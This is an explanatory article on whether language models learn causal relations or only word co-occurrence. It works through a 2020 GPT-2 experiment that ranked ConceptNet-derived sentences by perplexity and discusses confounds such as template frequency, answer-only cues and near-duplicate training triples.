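# Do language models learn causal relations or only co-occurrence? Tests with commonsense statements that differ only in the relation

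## The question and the concepts it needs

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. After training on enough text, it produces many statements about causes, and most of them are right. The model may have learned causal relations, or it may have learned only which expressions tend to appear together, which is often enough to produce a sensible sentence. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to keep a pair of concepts fixed, change the relation stated between them, and see whether the model's preference changes as it should.

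The example that runs through the discussion comes from Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation*, a paper on getting a model to write coherent short stories. Take these statements:

- car accident causes injury
- car accident leads to injury
- car accident is driven by injury

In "car accident causes injury", replacing "causes" with "leads to" preserves the meaning, but replacing it with "is driven by" wrongly makes the injury the source of the accident. A model that has learned the causal relation should therefore accept "leads to" and reject "is driven by". A model that has learned only that car accidents and injury are related has no basis for distinguishing the statements, since all of them mention both, and would accept "car accident prevents injury" just as readily.

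Commonsense causal statements, unlike laws of physics, allow exceptions. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (Cui, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines commonsense causality as our intuition of how one event, fact, process, state or object helps to bring about another. It gives the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer even though some heavy smokers never develop it. Likewise, "car accident causes injury" counts as true although many accidents injure nobody, and researchers test whether a model prefers the more reasonable statement.

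### How a model comes to assign probabilities

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network. Large models have billions or trillions of them.

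Pretraining sets those numbers. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played with human volunteers, who had to guess a hidden text piece by piece and heard the right answer after each mistake. The model guesses the next token of a real text, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters so that the correct token becomes more probable in that context. This happens over billions or trillions of tokens. The quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is

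loss = −[log P(u₁) + log P(u₂ | u₁) + … + log P(u_T | u₁ … u_T₋₁)]

where u₁ to u_T are the tokens of the text and the bar means "given". The loss is small when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came.

This formula has no term for causes or truth, so a model can learn any regularity that improves its guesses. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model could pick up arithmetic from a sentence such as "The square root of 4 is 2", and that by the same process it could learn to associate professors with male pronouns. Learning that accidents cause injury would improve prediction, but so would learning only that the two words often appear together.

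After pretraining, developers of current systems usually add instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and responses, and then further stages that reward preferred or verifiably correct answers. Guan and colleagues used "post-training" for something simpler. They continued training GPT-2, a pretrained model that OpenAI released in 2019, on next-token prediction with sentences that state everyday facts.

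Because the model assigns a probability to each next token, anyone with access to those numbers can compute the probability of a whole sentence, including one the model would never produce by itself. As Chang and Bergen (2023) explain in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of over 250 studies, one multiplies the probabilities token by token:

P(w₁ w₂ … w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁ … w_N₋₁)

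### Perplexity

This product has an awkward property for comparing sentences: each extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, so long sentences come out less probable than short ones almost regardless of content. Perplexity corrects for length. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it as the inverse of the probability, with the Nth root taken for a text of N tokens:

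perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means that the model found the text more expected. Suppose that each word of "car accident causes injury" is one token, and that a model assigns these invented probabilities:

| Token | car | accident | causes | injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given the tokens before it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The product is 0.000001, or one in a million. The perplexity is the fourth root of a million, about 31.6. This can be read as an average number of options, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had chosen among 32 equally likely tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely, every text has a perplexity of exactly 3. If a model instead gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue"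 has a perplexity of 1.89.

When "prevents" replaces "causes", "car" and "accident" keep their probabilities because the model processes text from left to right. If "prevents" has a probability of 0.0005 in this position and "injury" has a probability of 0.02 after it, the product falls to one in a hundred million and the perplexity rises to 100. The model therefore assigns a higher probability to the statement with "causes". The whole difference comes from the probability of the relation word after "car accident" and the probability of "injury" after the relation word.

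### Triples, ConceptNet and templates

A test needs many facts, and a convenient source is ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge that Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) describe in *ConceptNet 5.5*. It stores each fact as a triple of a head concept, a relation and a tail concept, such as (dog, HasA, tail) or (car accident, Causes, injury). Version 5.5 has over 21 million triples, which link more than 8 million words and phrases. About 18 million of the triples come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The everyday facts come largely from volunteers in the Open Mind Common Sense project and from players of online games that collect such facts. Guan and colleagues used only 605,000 triples, drawn from the Open Mind entries.

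ConceptNet 5.5 sorts its links under 36 core relations, and Speer and colleagues mark each as symmetric or asymmetric. RelatedTo is symmetric, so if car accidents are related to injury, injury is related to car accidents. Causes is asymmetric. The worry about language models is that they may have learned something equivalent to (car accident, RelatedTo, injury) when they should have learned something equivalent to (car accident, Causes, injury).

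Language models take sentences as input, so researchers turn the triples into sentences with templates, which are fixed wordings with two gaps. The template "X is used for Y" turns (telephone, UsedFor, communication) into "telephone is used for communication", and "X causes Y" turns the accident triple into "car accident causes injury". The resulting relation-labelled statements often lack an article, but Guan and colleagues preferred them to bare triples because a label such as "UsedFor" is not English and would have clashed with the syntax GPT-2 had learned.

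Most relations allow more than one template. Causes can also be written as "X leads to Y", and other templates could use "bring about" or "result in", which are among the causal connectives listed in Cui and colleagues' survey. So a researcher can keep the triple fixed and change only its wording, or keep the two concepts fixed and use the template of a different relation. Guan and colleagues did both in 2020 and compared the perplexities.

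### What "only co-occurrence" can mean

Pair co-occurrence is how often two concepts appear near each other in text, regardless of how the text relates them. It can lead a model to a wrong answer. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, recount earlier findings that models gave Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often alongside "Canada", while the relation in the question had little effect on the answer.

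Triple co-occurrence is how often two concepts appear together with a particular relation word in a particular order. A model that has learned these frequencies will assign a high probability to "injury" after "car accident causes" because that sequence, or a similar one, is common in its training data. It will assign a low probability to "car accident is driven by injury" because hardly anybody writes that. Such a model can get all three of the opening statements right even though it may have learned only which words go together.

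Beyond both lies a usable relation, one that the model can restate in other words, turn around correctly and apply to cases it has not met. From "car accident causes injury" it should get to the conclusion that fewer accidents would mean fewer injuries, whether or not it has read that sentence. (Whether even this would amount to understanding causes is a further dispute, in which some critics call language models "causal parrots".)

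In the literature, the phrase "the model only learned co-occurrence" can mean either of the first two of these ideas. Guan and colleagues mean the pair when they write of "simple relevance (or, co-occurrence)". Zhang and colleagues mean the triple when they write of co-occurrence statistics. They define a fact as having statistical co-occurrence if its head, relation and tail appear together in a passage, in any order, more often than that head and relation appear with any other tail. Evidence that a model is sensitive to the relation word counts against the pair version but not the triple version.

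Zhang and colleagues propose a way to detect the difference. Write h for the head, r for the relation and t for the tail, and let t′ be some other tail of the same kind. They compute two ratios:

comparison ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t′ | r, h)

negation ratio = p(t | r, h) / p(t | not r, h)

With France as the head, the comparison ratio compares "Paris" with "London" as the continuation of "The capital city of France is". The negation ratio compares "Paris" as the continuation of that sentence with "Paris" as the continuation of "The capital city of France is not". A model that has learned only the co-occurrence of the triple will have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, because adding "not" leaves "capital", "France" and "Paris" in place. A model that has learned the fact should have high values for both ratios.

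Zhang and colleagues also tested models with questions about invented facts, for instance that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for its lion. A model can answer "Which animal is Copperton famous for?" by continuing a familiar string. That is harder when the question is which city is famous for its lion, or when it is which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, which requires combining two facts. Models trained on plain statements of such facts did far better on the direct question than on the others, so triple co-occurrence without a usable relation does happen in training.

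A model can move between these conditions during training. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed small models through training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models chose the country mentioned more often in the training text, which was France (about 211 million mentions, against 67 million for Brazil). Next they chose by position in the question. They chose by area only later, and only if the training mixture contained enough worked comparisons. Much larger models trained on ordinary text went through these phases in the same order, though some skipped one. Frequently mentioned countries also tend to be large, so the early strategy often gave the right answer, and one could not tell from a correct answer alone how the model had reached it. Even late in training, the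 small models were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

### Converse and reversed statements

A causal statement such as "car accident causes injury" can be changed in two ways that are easy to confuse. The converse statement, "injury is caused by car accident", expresses the same relation and is true whenever the original is. The reversed statement, "injury causes car accident", swaps cause and effect and is normally false, though some causes run both ways (poverty causes illness and illness causes poverty). Because the verb can be active or passive, the order of the concepts alone does not show which one the sentence presents as the cause.

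| Statement | Mentioned first | Presented as the cause | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| car accident causes injury | car accident | car accident | yes |
| injury is caused by car accident (converse) | injury | car accident | yes |
| injury causes car accident (reversed) | injury | injury | no |
| car accident is caused by injury (reversed) | car accident | injury | no |

"Car accident is driven by injury" belongs with the last row. Pair co-occurrence does not let a model distinguish any of the four rows. With triple co-occurrence, the result depends on the training text. A model that has often read "car accident causes injury" may still rate the converse as unlikely if few writers phrase it that way. A model that has learned a usable relation should be able to infer the converse from the original without separate examples.

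### Two measures of agreement

A researcher has to choose what counts as a model accepting a statement, because a program does not agree or disagree in the ordinary sense. One option is to use the model's probabilities, and say that it accepts "car accident leads to injury" if this sentence has lower perplexity than a rival. Some researchers instead report the average log probability per token, which ranks sentences identically because it is the logarithm of perplexity with its sign changed. The other option is prompting, which means asking the model whether a car accident leads to injury and scoring the reply.

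The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on more than the property under study. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) separate a sentence's grammar from its message and argue that a rarely expressed message lowers the sentence's probability even when the grammar is good. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", which is consistent with people rarely talking about several moons. They therefore recommend comparing only sentences with nearly the same message. Causal tests can only partly follow this advice. They keep the concepts the same, but a true and a false causal statement must differ in message, so a low probability may mean that a statement is false or only that people rarely make it.

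Prompting has a different weakness, because a model must both apply what it has learned and report the result in the form requested. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested prompts and direct probabilities on the same material. For example, they compared the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" directly after "The archer released the", then asked the models which word was more likely to come next. Across six models of the GPT-3.5 generation and earlier, direct probabilities generally did as well as prompts or better, and the two measures agreed less as the question became less like next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt is not conclusive evidence of missing knowledge. Later models follow instructions much better, so the gap may well have narrowed, but a wrong reply could still reflect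 either missing knowledge or a failure to report it.

Researchers often have to rely on prompting because companies that offer models only through their own services may withhold the probabilities. *CxMP* (2026), which tests whether models grasp the meanings of grammatical constructions, uses average log probabilities where they are available and prompts chat models such as GPT-5 to pick the likelier of two sentences labelled A and B. It shuffles the labels because a model may favour "A" whichever sentence it labels.

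## The 2020 relation-ranking experiment

Guan and colleagues wanted a model whose stories make causal sense, so they continued training GPT-2 on sentences that state everyday facts. They then had to check whether the model had learned the relations in those sentences or only which concepts appear together, because a model that only links accidents with injuries can still write a story in which the injury comes before the accident.

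GPT-2's own stories illustrate the problem. Given an opening that mentioned a bus and an accident, GPT-2 wrote about a bus driver and the passengers and never returned to the accident, possibly because "accident" appeared less than 7% as often as "bus" in its training text. A version of GPT-2 also trained on short stories did little better with the same opening. Its narrator got a flat tyre, stopped driving, and then drove to a party.

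### Training in three stages

The researchers began with the small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and kept the parameters that OpenAI had released. GPT-2 is now outdated, and this version was small even in 2020. That year, in *MEGATRON-CNTRL*, Xu, Patwary and colleagues also turned ConceptNet triples into sentences to improve stories. When they scaled their model from 124 million to 8.3 billion parameters, its consistency score in human evaluation rose from 74.5% to 93.0%. The scores below are therefore not evidence of how a current model would do on the same test.

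Besides ConceptNet, Guan and colleagues used ATOMIC, a collection of if-then facts about ordinary events, such as what a person probably intended by an action or how it affects someone else. They trained on 600,000 sentences from ConceptNet and 574,267 from ATOMIC, and held out 2,400 ConceptNet triples for testing.

Guan and colleagues turned triples into sentences with a method from Levy and colleagues (2017), which *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022) describes as mapping each type of relation to at least one readable sentence. Guan and colleagues' paper includes few of the resulting templates. Besides the telephone sentence, it gives "eiffel tower is at paris" for (eiffel tower, AtLocation, paris) and two examples from ATOMIC. The triple (PersonX cooks spaghetti, xIntent, to eat) becomes "PersonX cooks spaghetti. PersonX wants to eat." The triple (PersonX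 dates for years, oEffect, continue dating) becomes "PersonX dates for years. PersonY will continue dating." The README for their code has commands for training and for writing stories, but no templates and no command for the relation test. The best guide to the wording for Causes is therefore the paper's example, "car accident causes injury".

The model trained on these knowledge sentences with the same next-token loss as on ordinary text. Nothing in the procedure marked "causes" as a relation or "injury" as an effect. Any improvement on the relation test therefore had to come from the content of the sentences.

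In the last stage the model trained on 88,344 five-sentence stories from a corpus called ROCStories. Here the researchers added a second task. They made three kinds of fake story, by shuffling the sentences after the first, by replacing one of them with a sentence from elsewhere, or by repeating one, and the model had to classify each story as true or as one of the three fakes. They combined the two tasks in a single loss:

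total loss = next-token loss + 0.05 × classification loss

The next-token loss was computed only on true stories, so the model was not trained to generate the fake ones. The extra task was meant to teach it the normal order of causes and consequences.

Guan and colleagues ran the relation test after all three stages. The model therefore had to retain what it had learned from the knowledge sentences through a long round of training on stories, which state very few facts in the form "X causes Y".

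### Three sentences for each fact

For each test triple, Guan and colleagues compared three relation-labelled statements. For the accident triple they might look like this:

| Sentence | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | the template from the knowledge training | car accident causes injury |
| Correct | a synonym replaces the relation words | car accident leads to injury |
| Wrong | a randomly chosen relation replaces the right one | car accident is used for injury |

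The last example is an illustration, because the paper does not list its random substitutions. The paper's own example of a false statement, "car accident is driven by injury", swaps cause and effect, which makes it harder to reject than most random substitutions would be. A random choice among ConceptNet's relations will usually produce something closer to nonsense, but occasionally it will produce a true sentence. A scoring model that Li, Taheri and colleagues trained on ConceptNet gave "drive fast" and "accident" a score of 0.993 for Causes and 0.986 for HasSubevent, so a test that counted the HasSubevent sentence as wrong would penalise a reasonable answer.

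The researchers then computed the perplexity of all three sentences. They counted a case as correct if the wrong sentence had the highest perplexity, meaning it was the least expected under the model. Ordering the sentences at random would give the correct result in 33.3% of cases.

Suppose a model gives the sentence with "causes" a perplexity of 40, the one with "leads to" 55 and the one with "is used for" 90. This case counts as correct. If the "leads to" sentence had a perplexity of 95 instead, the case would count as a failure, even though "causes" still had a lower perplexity than "is used for". To distinguish such cases, Guan and colleagues also compared the sentences two at a time and recorded how often each had the lower perplexity.

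The paper does not report the number of cases scored. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 2,400, so the researchers may have left out some triples or drawn more than one wrong sentence for some. With roughly 2,400 cases, the sampling error on each percentage would be about one percentage point.

Some of the test triples may also have been false. Guan and colleagues cite *Commonsense Knowledge Base Completion* (Li, Taheri and colleagues, 2016) for their ConceptNet data, and the sizes of the two datasets match, with 600,000 triples for training, 2,400 across two development sets, and 2,400 for testing. Li and colleagues made half of their test triples false on purpose, to test whether a system could tell true facts from corrupted ones. Guan and colleagues describe their own split as random and do not mention false triples. If some remained, both "correct" sentences for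 those triples would also be false, and the scores would probably understate what the models had learned.

### Results

Guan and colleagues tested four models that began as the same pretrained GPT-2 and differed only in the training that followed. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Further training | Ranking accuracy | Correct beats wrong | Training beats correct | Training beats wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
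| Pretrained GPT-2 | none | 39.28 | 53.83 | 44.74 | 49.87 |
| Story-trained GPT-2 | stories | 47.48 | 60.31 | 39.57 | 56.01 |
| Full model without knowledge | stories, fake-story task | 48.07 | 62.07 | 42.43 | 55.64 |
| Full model | knowledge sentences, stories, fake-story task | 67.07 | 71.91 | 55.76 | 79.89 |

Pretrained GPT-2 scored 39.28%. With about 2,400 cases, this is too far above the 33.3% expected by chance to be a sampling accident, but it is still a poor result. When the model had to choose between the training sentence and the wrong one, it did no better than chance (49.87%). If the pairwise figures come from the same cases as the ranking, GPT-2 preferred at least one of the other sentences to the wrong one in 53.83 + 49.87 − 39.28 = 64.42% of cases, so it ranked the wrong sentence as the most expected of the three in the other 35.58%, almost as often as it ranked it last.

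Story training raised accuracy by 8.20 points. The stories rarely state facts outright, but they consist of simple sentences about everyday events, and either the content or the plain style could have helped. Training on recognising fake stories added another 0.59 points, which is within the sampling error, so learning to notice disordered stories seems to have had no effect on how the model ranked relations within single sentences.

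The full model reached 67.07% accuracy, compared with 48.07% for an otherwise identical version that skipped the knowledge sentences. By the same calculation as before, the wrong sentence ranked above both others in 15.27% of cases with the knowledge sentences and in 30.36% without them.

The pairwise comparisons help explain this gain. "Training beats correct" keeps the fact fixed and varies only the wording, so a model that treated the two wordings as equivalent would score about 50%. The three models without knowledge sentences all scored below that, so they preferred the synonyms, probably because some of the training templates are stiff English ("eiffel tower is at paris"). Training on the knowledge sentences raised the figure from 42.43% to 55.76%. Guan and colleagues take this as a sign that the full model had almost no preference between the two wordings. That is fair, but the 13-point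 rise also means that the model had become used to its training wording.

In "training beats wrong", the familiar wording and the right relation favour the same answer, and here the knowledge sentences brought the largest gain, from 55.64% to 79.89%. "Correct beats wrong" is a better measure of the relation itself, because the model had not been trained to express that relation with the synonym. The gain there was smaller, from 62.07% to 71.91%. The knowledge sentences therefore helped about two and a half times as much with the trained wording (24.25 points) as with the synonym (9.84 points). A model that had only memorised strings of words would not show the second gain, but a large part of the improvement depended on the words used to express the relation in training. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that learns triple co-occurrence and generalises from it to some extent.

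### What Guan and colleagues concluded

Guan and colleagues conclude that their model has learned "the specific causal relations" between two concepts as well as their "simple relevance". They write that GPT-2 without external knowledge "relies more on frequency to score relations" and therefore can hardly distinguish the kinds of sentence.

The part about GPT-2 fits the scores. The frequency explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, because the researchers did not count how often the sentences or their parts occur in GPT-2's training text. The table also doesn't justify the word "causal". The test set came from all of ConceptNet, which has 34 relations in the version they used, including location and purpose. They report one accuracy for all relations and none for Causes alone. A model could reach 67.07% by handling "is at" and "is used for" well and "causes" badly,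 or the reverse.

Still, the last two rows make a clean comparison, because the network and the next-token objective are the same in both. GPT-2 had been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, which mentions car accidents, telephones and Paris, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing the right relation between such concepts. It improved substantially after further training on some 1.2 million short sentences that state relations outright. A model of this kind can therefore learn something about relations by predicting text, at least when the text states them plainly and often. This experiment doesn't test whether larger models learn the same from ordinary text alone.

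### Did the gain carry over to stories?

A model that had learned how causes work should be able to use that knowledge outside sentences of the form "X causes Y". Two results from Guan and colleagues' story evaluation are relevant, though they did not design the evaluation to test this.

One test ranked whole stories. The researchers took 1,000 human-written stories from the test set and made four altered versions of each, swapping a different pair of neighbouring sentences each time, to measure whether a model captures causal and temporal dependencies. A model passed if the original had the lowest perplexity of the five, so random guessing would score 20%. Pretrained GPT-2 scored 44.8% and story-trained GPT-2 69.6%. The full model scored 72.7%, against 71.5% for the version without knowledge sentences. The knowledge sentences raised accuracy by 19 points on the relation test but by only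 1.2 points here, a gain that could be due to chance with 1,000 stories.

The other result is more favourable. Human judges compared 200 stories by the full model with 200 by the version without knowledge sentences, on how well they followed from their openings and whether their causes and timing made sense. The judges preferred the full model's story in 48% of cases and the other in 29%, and the rest were ties. The knowledge sentences therefore improved the stories in a way that readers noticed, but this need not have come from a better grasp of causes. Better knowledge of which concepts belong together would be enough to produce the improvement. The full model's stories also contained more pairs of concepts that ConceptNet or ATOMIC links (18.48 per story, against 13.95), and a story that mentions a breakdown, a tow truck and a ride home will seem more sensible than one that moves on to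 unrelated things.

### How little did GPT-2 know?

The low score of pretrained GPT-2 may also have something to do with the way the researchers asked. A year earlier, Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, had also turned ConceptNet triples into sentences and scored them with a pretrained model, without training it on ConceptNet first. Their main model was BERT-large, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap. Instead of the perplexity of the whole sentence, they used a weighted version of

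score = log p(tail | head, relation) − log p(tail | relation)

This measures how much more probable the tail becomes when the model is given the head. For (car accident, Causes, injury), it compares the probability of "injury" in "car accident causes ___" with its probability when "car accident" is also hidden. A tail therefore doesn't score higher just because it is common after "causes".

Feldman and colleagues applied this to the test set of Li and colleagues, in which half of the triples are false, and measured the result by F1, a score that combines how many of the accepted triples were true with how many of the true ones the method found (100 is perfect). The wording turned out to matter a good deal:

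| How they worded the triple | F1 |
|---|---|
| relation name split into words ("ferret at location pet store") | 68.8 |
| one fixed template | 72.2 |
| one fixed template with grammar corrections | 74.4 |
| several templates and corrections, from which GPT-2 picked the most natural sentence | 78.8 |

In a sample of 100 triples, the method reached an F1 of 79.1 where the sentence was grammatical and 66.7 where it was not. Guan and colleagues used fixed templates, and their examples lack articles and capital letters. Perplexity on such sentences partly measures how odd the English is, and pretrained GPT-2 had not yet been trained on the 600,000 sentences that would have made this style familiar. Its score of 39.28% may therefore somewhat understate its knowledge of relations.

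The two experiments made their false triples differently. Li and colleagues replaced the head, the relation or the tail, each a third of the time. In two thirds of their false triples, then, the concepts usually did not fit together, and BERT could have rejected the triple from pair co-occurrence alone. Guan and colleagues changed only the relation, which removes that shortcut. The gap between GPT-2's near-chance ranking and BERT's respectable F1 probably comes partly from GPT-2's harder question and partly from the better wording and scoring in BERT's test. Neither paper applies Feldman and colleagues' wording and scoring to triples that differ only in the relation, which would separate the two explanations.

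## What a correct ranking can and cannot show

Because all three sentences about a fact contain the same concepts, pair co-occurrence alone cannot produce a correct ranking. Suppose that a model has learned only pair co-occurrence and the general frequency of relation words. Its log probability for a sentence with head h, template k and tail t would then be

log P(h, k, t) = f(h, t) + g(k)

where f is larger for concepts that often appear together and g is larger for common templates. The three sentences share h and t, so f drops out of the comparison, however strongly the model associates accidents with injury. Only g can affect the ranking, and g has nothing to do with accidents.

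Older causal tests lack this property. One is COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives), a set of 1,000 questions described in *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012). A system reads a sentence and picks the more plausible cause or result from two others. For example, after "The man lost his balance on the ladder", it must choose between "He fell off the ladder" and "He climbed up the ladder". COPA keeps the relation fixed and changes the concepts, so association can help. The best method in *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011) was a simple statistic of how often the words of the two sentences appeared near each other in a large collection of personal stories. It answered 65.4% of the test questions correctly, where guessing gives 50% and people reach 99%. On the test by Guan and colleagues, the same statistic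 would give all three sentences the same score.

Still, a model can rank the three sentences correctly for several reasons besides knowing how accidents and injury are related.

### Templates that are probable anyway

The template term g can produce a correct ranking by itself. Suppose a model gives "causes" a log probability of −9, "leads to" −10 and "is a symbol of" −14, whatever the concepts. If the random wrong relation for the accident triple happens to be "is a symbol of", the model passes. The same log probabilities would make it rank "dove causes peace" above "dove is a symbol of peace".

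Whether these gains and losses cancel over the whole test depends on how the researchers drew the wrong relations. If they drew them in the same proportions as the right ones, a favoured template would appear in wrong sentences about as often as in right ones, and the preference would help the model little. But if a few common relations supply most of the facts and the researchers drew each relation with equal probability, the wrong sentences would mostly use the wording of rare relations. A model that prefers common wordings would then beat chance without using the concepts at all. Guan and colleagues say only that they replaced the relations at random.

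Word cues of this kind have inflated scores on COPA. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained the language model RoBERTa on the two possible answers without the sentence they were supposed to explain. RoBERTa still chose correctly in 59.6% of cases, partly because small words were unevenly distributed between correct and wrong answers. The word "a" appeared in only one of the two answers in 106 of the 500 training questions, and that answer was correct in 57.5% of them. When "the" appeared in only one answer, that answer was correct 38.8% of the time.

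Kavumba and colleagues then divided the test questions into 190 that the model without the premise got right every time and the remaining 310. BERT trained on the full questions scored 83.9% on the easy group and 71.9% on the hard one. To remove the cues, the researchers wrote a mirrored partner for each training question, with the same two answers and a new premise that made the other answer correct. For "The stain came out of the shirt", the right cause is "I bleached the shirt" and the wrong one is "I patched the shirt". The mirrored premise is "The shirt did not have a hole anymore". Each answer is now correct once and wrong once, so its wording alone does not show whether it is correct. After training on the balanced questions, BERT scored 74.7% on the easy group and 74.4% on the hard one, and RoBERTa scored 88.9% and 89.0%. BERT had been using the cues, but it did nearly as well overall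 without them.

Other commonsense tests have worse problems. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reports that on the Cs-Ex benchmark, where chance is 33.3%, RoBERTa reached 82.1% or 85.4% accuracy, depending on its size, when given only the answers. The word "not" was the best clue to the correct answer.

A relation test could be checked in the same way by scoring the templates without the concepts. If a model also scores "something is a symbol of something" lower than "something causes something", its ranking of the accident sentences is little evidence that it has learned anything about accidents.

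A template's probability also depends on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3 choosing the most populous nation in North America. It correctly picks "USA" over "Canada", but picks "Canada" when "USA" is replaced by "U.S. of A.", because the unusual spelling has a low probability even when the model otherwise favors the right country. Causal statements can be affected in the same way. Cui and colleagues list nine common connectives for plain cause and effect, including "bring about" and "due to", which have to share the probability of a causal continuation, while a relation with one usual wording has no such competition. A model can therefore fail the test even if it has learned the fact.

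Holtzman and colleagues correct for it by dividing the probability of an answer in its context by its probability after a short neutral text:

score = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral text)

For a COPA question about a cause, the neutral text is "because". The correction raised accuracy on COPA from 68.4% to 74.4% for the smallest GPT-3 model and from 85.2% to 89.2% for the largest. The score that Feldman and colleagues used on ConceptNet is based on the same idea. It also leaves out the probability of the relation words, because it scores only the tail.

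### Wrong relations that are easy to reject

A random wrong relation is usually easier to reject than a reversed one. "Is used for" normally follows the name of a tool or other useful thing, and a model that has learned this will reject "car accident is used for injury" even if it has learned nothing about causes. If Guan and colleagues chose evenly among the 33 other relations, each came up for about 3% of the facts. So even if one of their templates expressed causation backwards, the model rarely had to reject it.

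A model can be good at spotting unrelated statements and still do no better than chance at telling which statement follows from the other. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) tests this with statements where the inference holds in only one direction. If somebody shopped in a place, they went there, but somebody who went there may not have shopped. The researchers trained RoBERTa to tell pairs of statements with the same meaning ("arrived at" and "got to") from unrelated pairs ("shopped in" and "fell ill in"). On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 79.1 on new pairs of this sort and 0.2 on pairs that differed only in direction.

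The figure measures entailment between statements rather than causation, and RoBERTa is an old model, so the result does not show how well current models handle causal direction. It does show that success against absurd alternatives does not predict success against reversed ones. A test of causal direction therefore needs reversed statements among its wrong answers.

### Words that suit one side of a relation

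People write that many different things cause injury, so a model can learn that "injury" is a typical effect without learning what causes it. It would then rate "car accident causes injury" highly because "injury" often follows "causes", and it might rate "joke causes injury" just as highly.

In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) found a similar problem in classifiers that learn category relations, such as that a cat is an animal. Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) explain the problem, called lexical memorisation, in *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*. If the training examples include (animal, cat), (animal, dog) and (animal, pig), a classifier can do well by accepting any pair that begins with "animal". One remedy is to let no word occur in both the training and the test pairs. A random split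 of ConceptNet doesn't do this, so a model may have seen "injury" as the tail of many Causes triples in training before it is tested on the one about car accidents.

In the notation used above, such a model adds two terms:

log P(h, k, t) = f(h, t) + g(k) + c(h, k) + e(k, t)

Here c measures how well the head suits the template, and e measures how well the tail suits it. No term in the formula depends on the head, relation and tail together, so the model has no knowledge of this particular fact. But c and e change with the relation, so they can determine the ranking.

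This strategy works quite well on ConceptNet. *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?* (Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small system that tells true ConceptNet triples from corrupted ones using only the fit between head and relation and the fit between tail and relation. On a random split of the data it reached an F1 of 0.755, against 0.809 for a neural network that processes the three parts together. Accepting every triple would give 0.667 if half are false, as in Li and colleagues' test set. With an added term for the fit between head and tail, the small system reached 0.822, although it still had no term for the triple as a whole.

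The head–tail term could help there because most false triples had a wrong head or tail. On the 2020 test, a system of this kind could pass only by fitting words to relations.

The entailment experiments suggest that a model can score well on a test of direction partly by using only one of the two statements. RoBERTa scored 82.9 when trained on the full directional pairs and still scored 48.9 when trained on only the second statement of each pair. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* concludes that the higher score came partly from accidental regularities in the data.

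### Stored triples and near-copies

A model may also have stored the fact as a sequence of words, which is triple co-occurrence in its plainest form.

This is arguably not a shortcut if the question is only whether the model has the fact. People, too, know many causal facts, such as that smoking causes cancer, only because somebody told them. But Guan and colleagues conclude that their model captures the specific causal relation, and for that it should be able to do more with the fact than repeat it. Their synonym sentence is a step toward testing this, but "leads to" is such a common phrase that GPT-2 may well have read the fact in both wordings. Only a count of the training text could settle whether it did.

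Holding out test triples protects against storage only if the training triples don't contain the same fact in slightly different words. In ConceptNet they often do. The test triple (egg, IsA, food) has a training counterpart (egg, IsA, type of food). Jastrzębski and colleagues had people compare test triples with their nearest neighbours among 100,000 training triples. They did this for Li and colleagues' test set, which consists of the triples that ConceptNet rates as most reliable, and for a random one:

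| Test set | Same relation, minor rewording | Different relation, minor rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' | 65% | 22% |
| Random | 21% | 10% |

It is unclear which row applies to the 2020 test, because its triples may be those of Li and colleagues. Guan and colleagues also trained on six times as many triples as the comparison above covers, so each test triple would be more likely to have a near-copy in the training data.

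Would this be enough to explain their result? The knowledge sentences raised ranking accuracy from 48.07% to 67.07%. Suppose that the model passed on every near-copy and did no better than before on all other facts. If q is the share of near-copies, then

q + (1 − q) × 0.4807 = 0.6707

which gives q ≈ 0.37. That is well above the 21% for a random split and well below the 65% for Li and colleagues' set. Near-copies might therefore account for the whole gain or for only part of it. To find out, one would have to report the accuracy separately for facts that are far from anything in the training set.

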